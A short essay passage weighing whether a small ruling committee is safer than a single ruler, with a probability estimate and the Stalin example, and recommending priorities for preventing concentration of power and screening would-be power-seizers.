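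Even a small committee would be much safer than one ruler in some respects. If each of five members has an independent 10% chance of having the worst aims, there is less than a 1% chance that three or more of them do. Deciding by majority vote would therefore remove most of the risk of rule by people with the worst aims. Five people are also enough for some real disagreement, though far too few to make it likely that any of them has rare and excellent values. But the values of members who seized power together wouldn't be independent, and the arrangement would last only until one member could get rid of the others, as Stalin did after starting as one member of a committee.

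For most of the views considered here, it makes sense to make preventing the concentration of power the first priority, and also to screen the few people best placed to seize power despite those efforts. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding extreme suffering should put much more effort into screening and into preventing threats between whichever powers remain.
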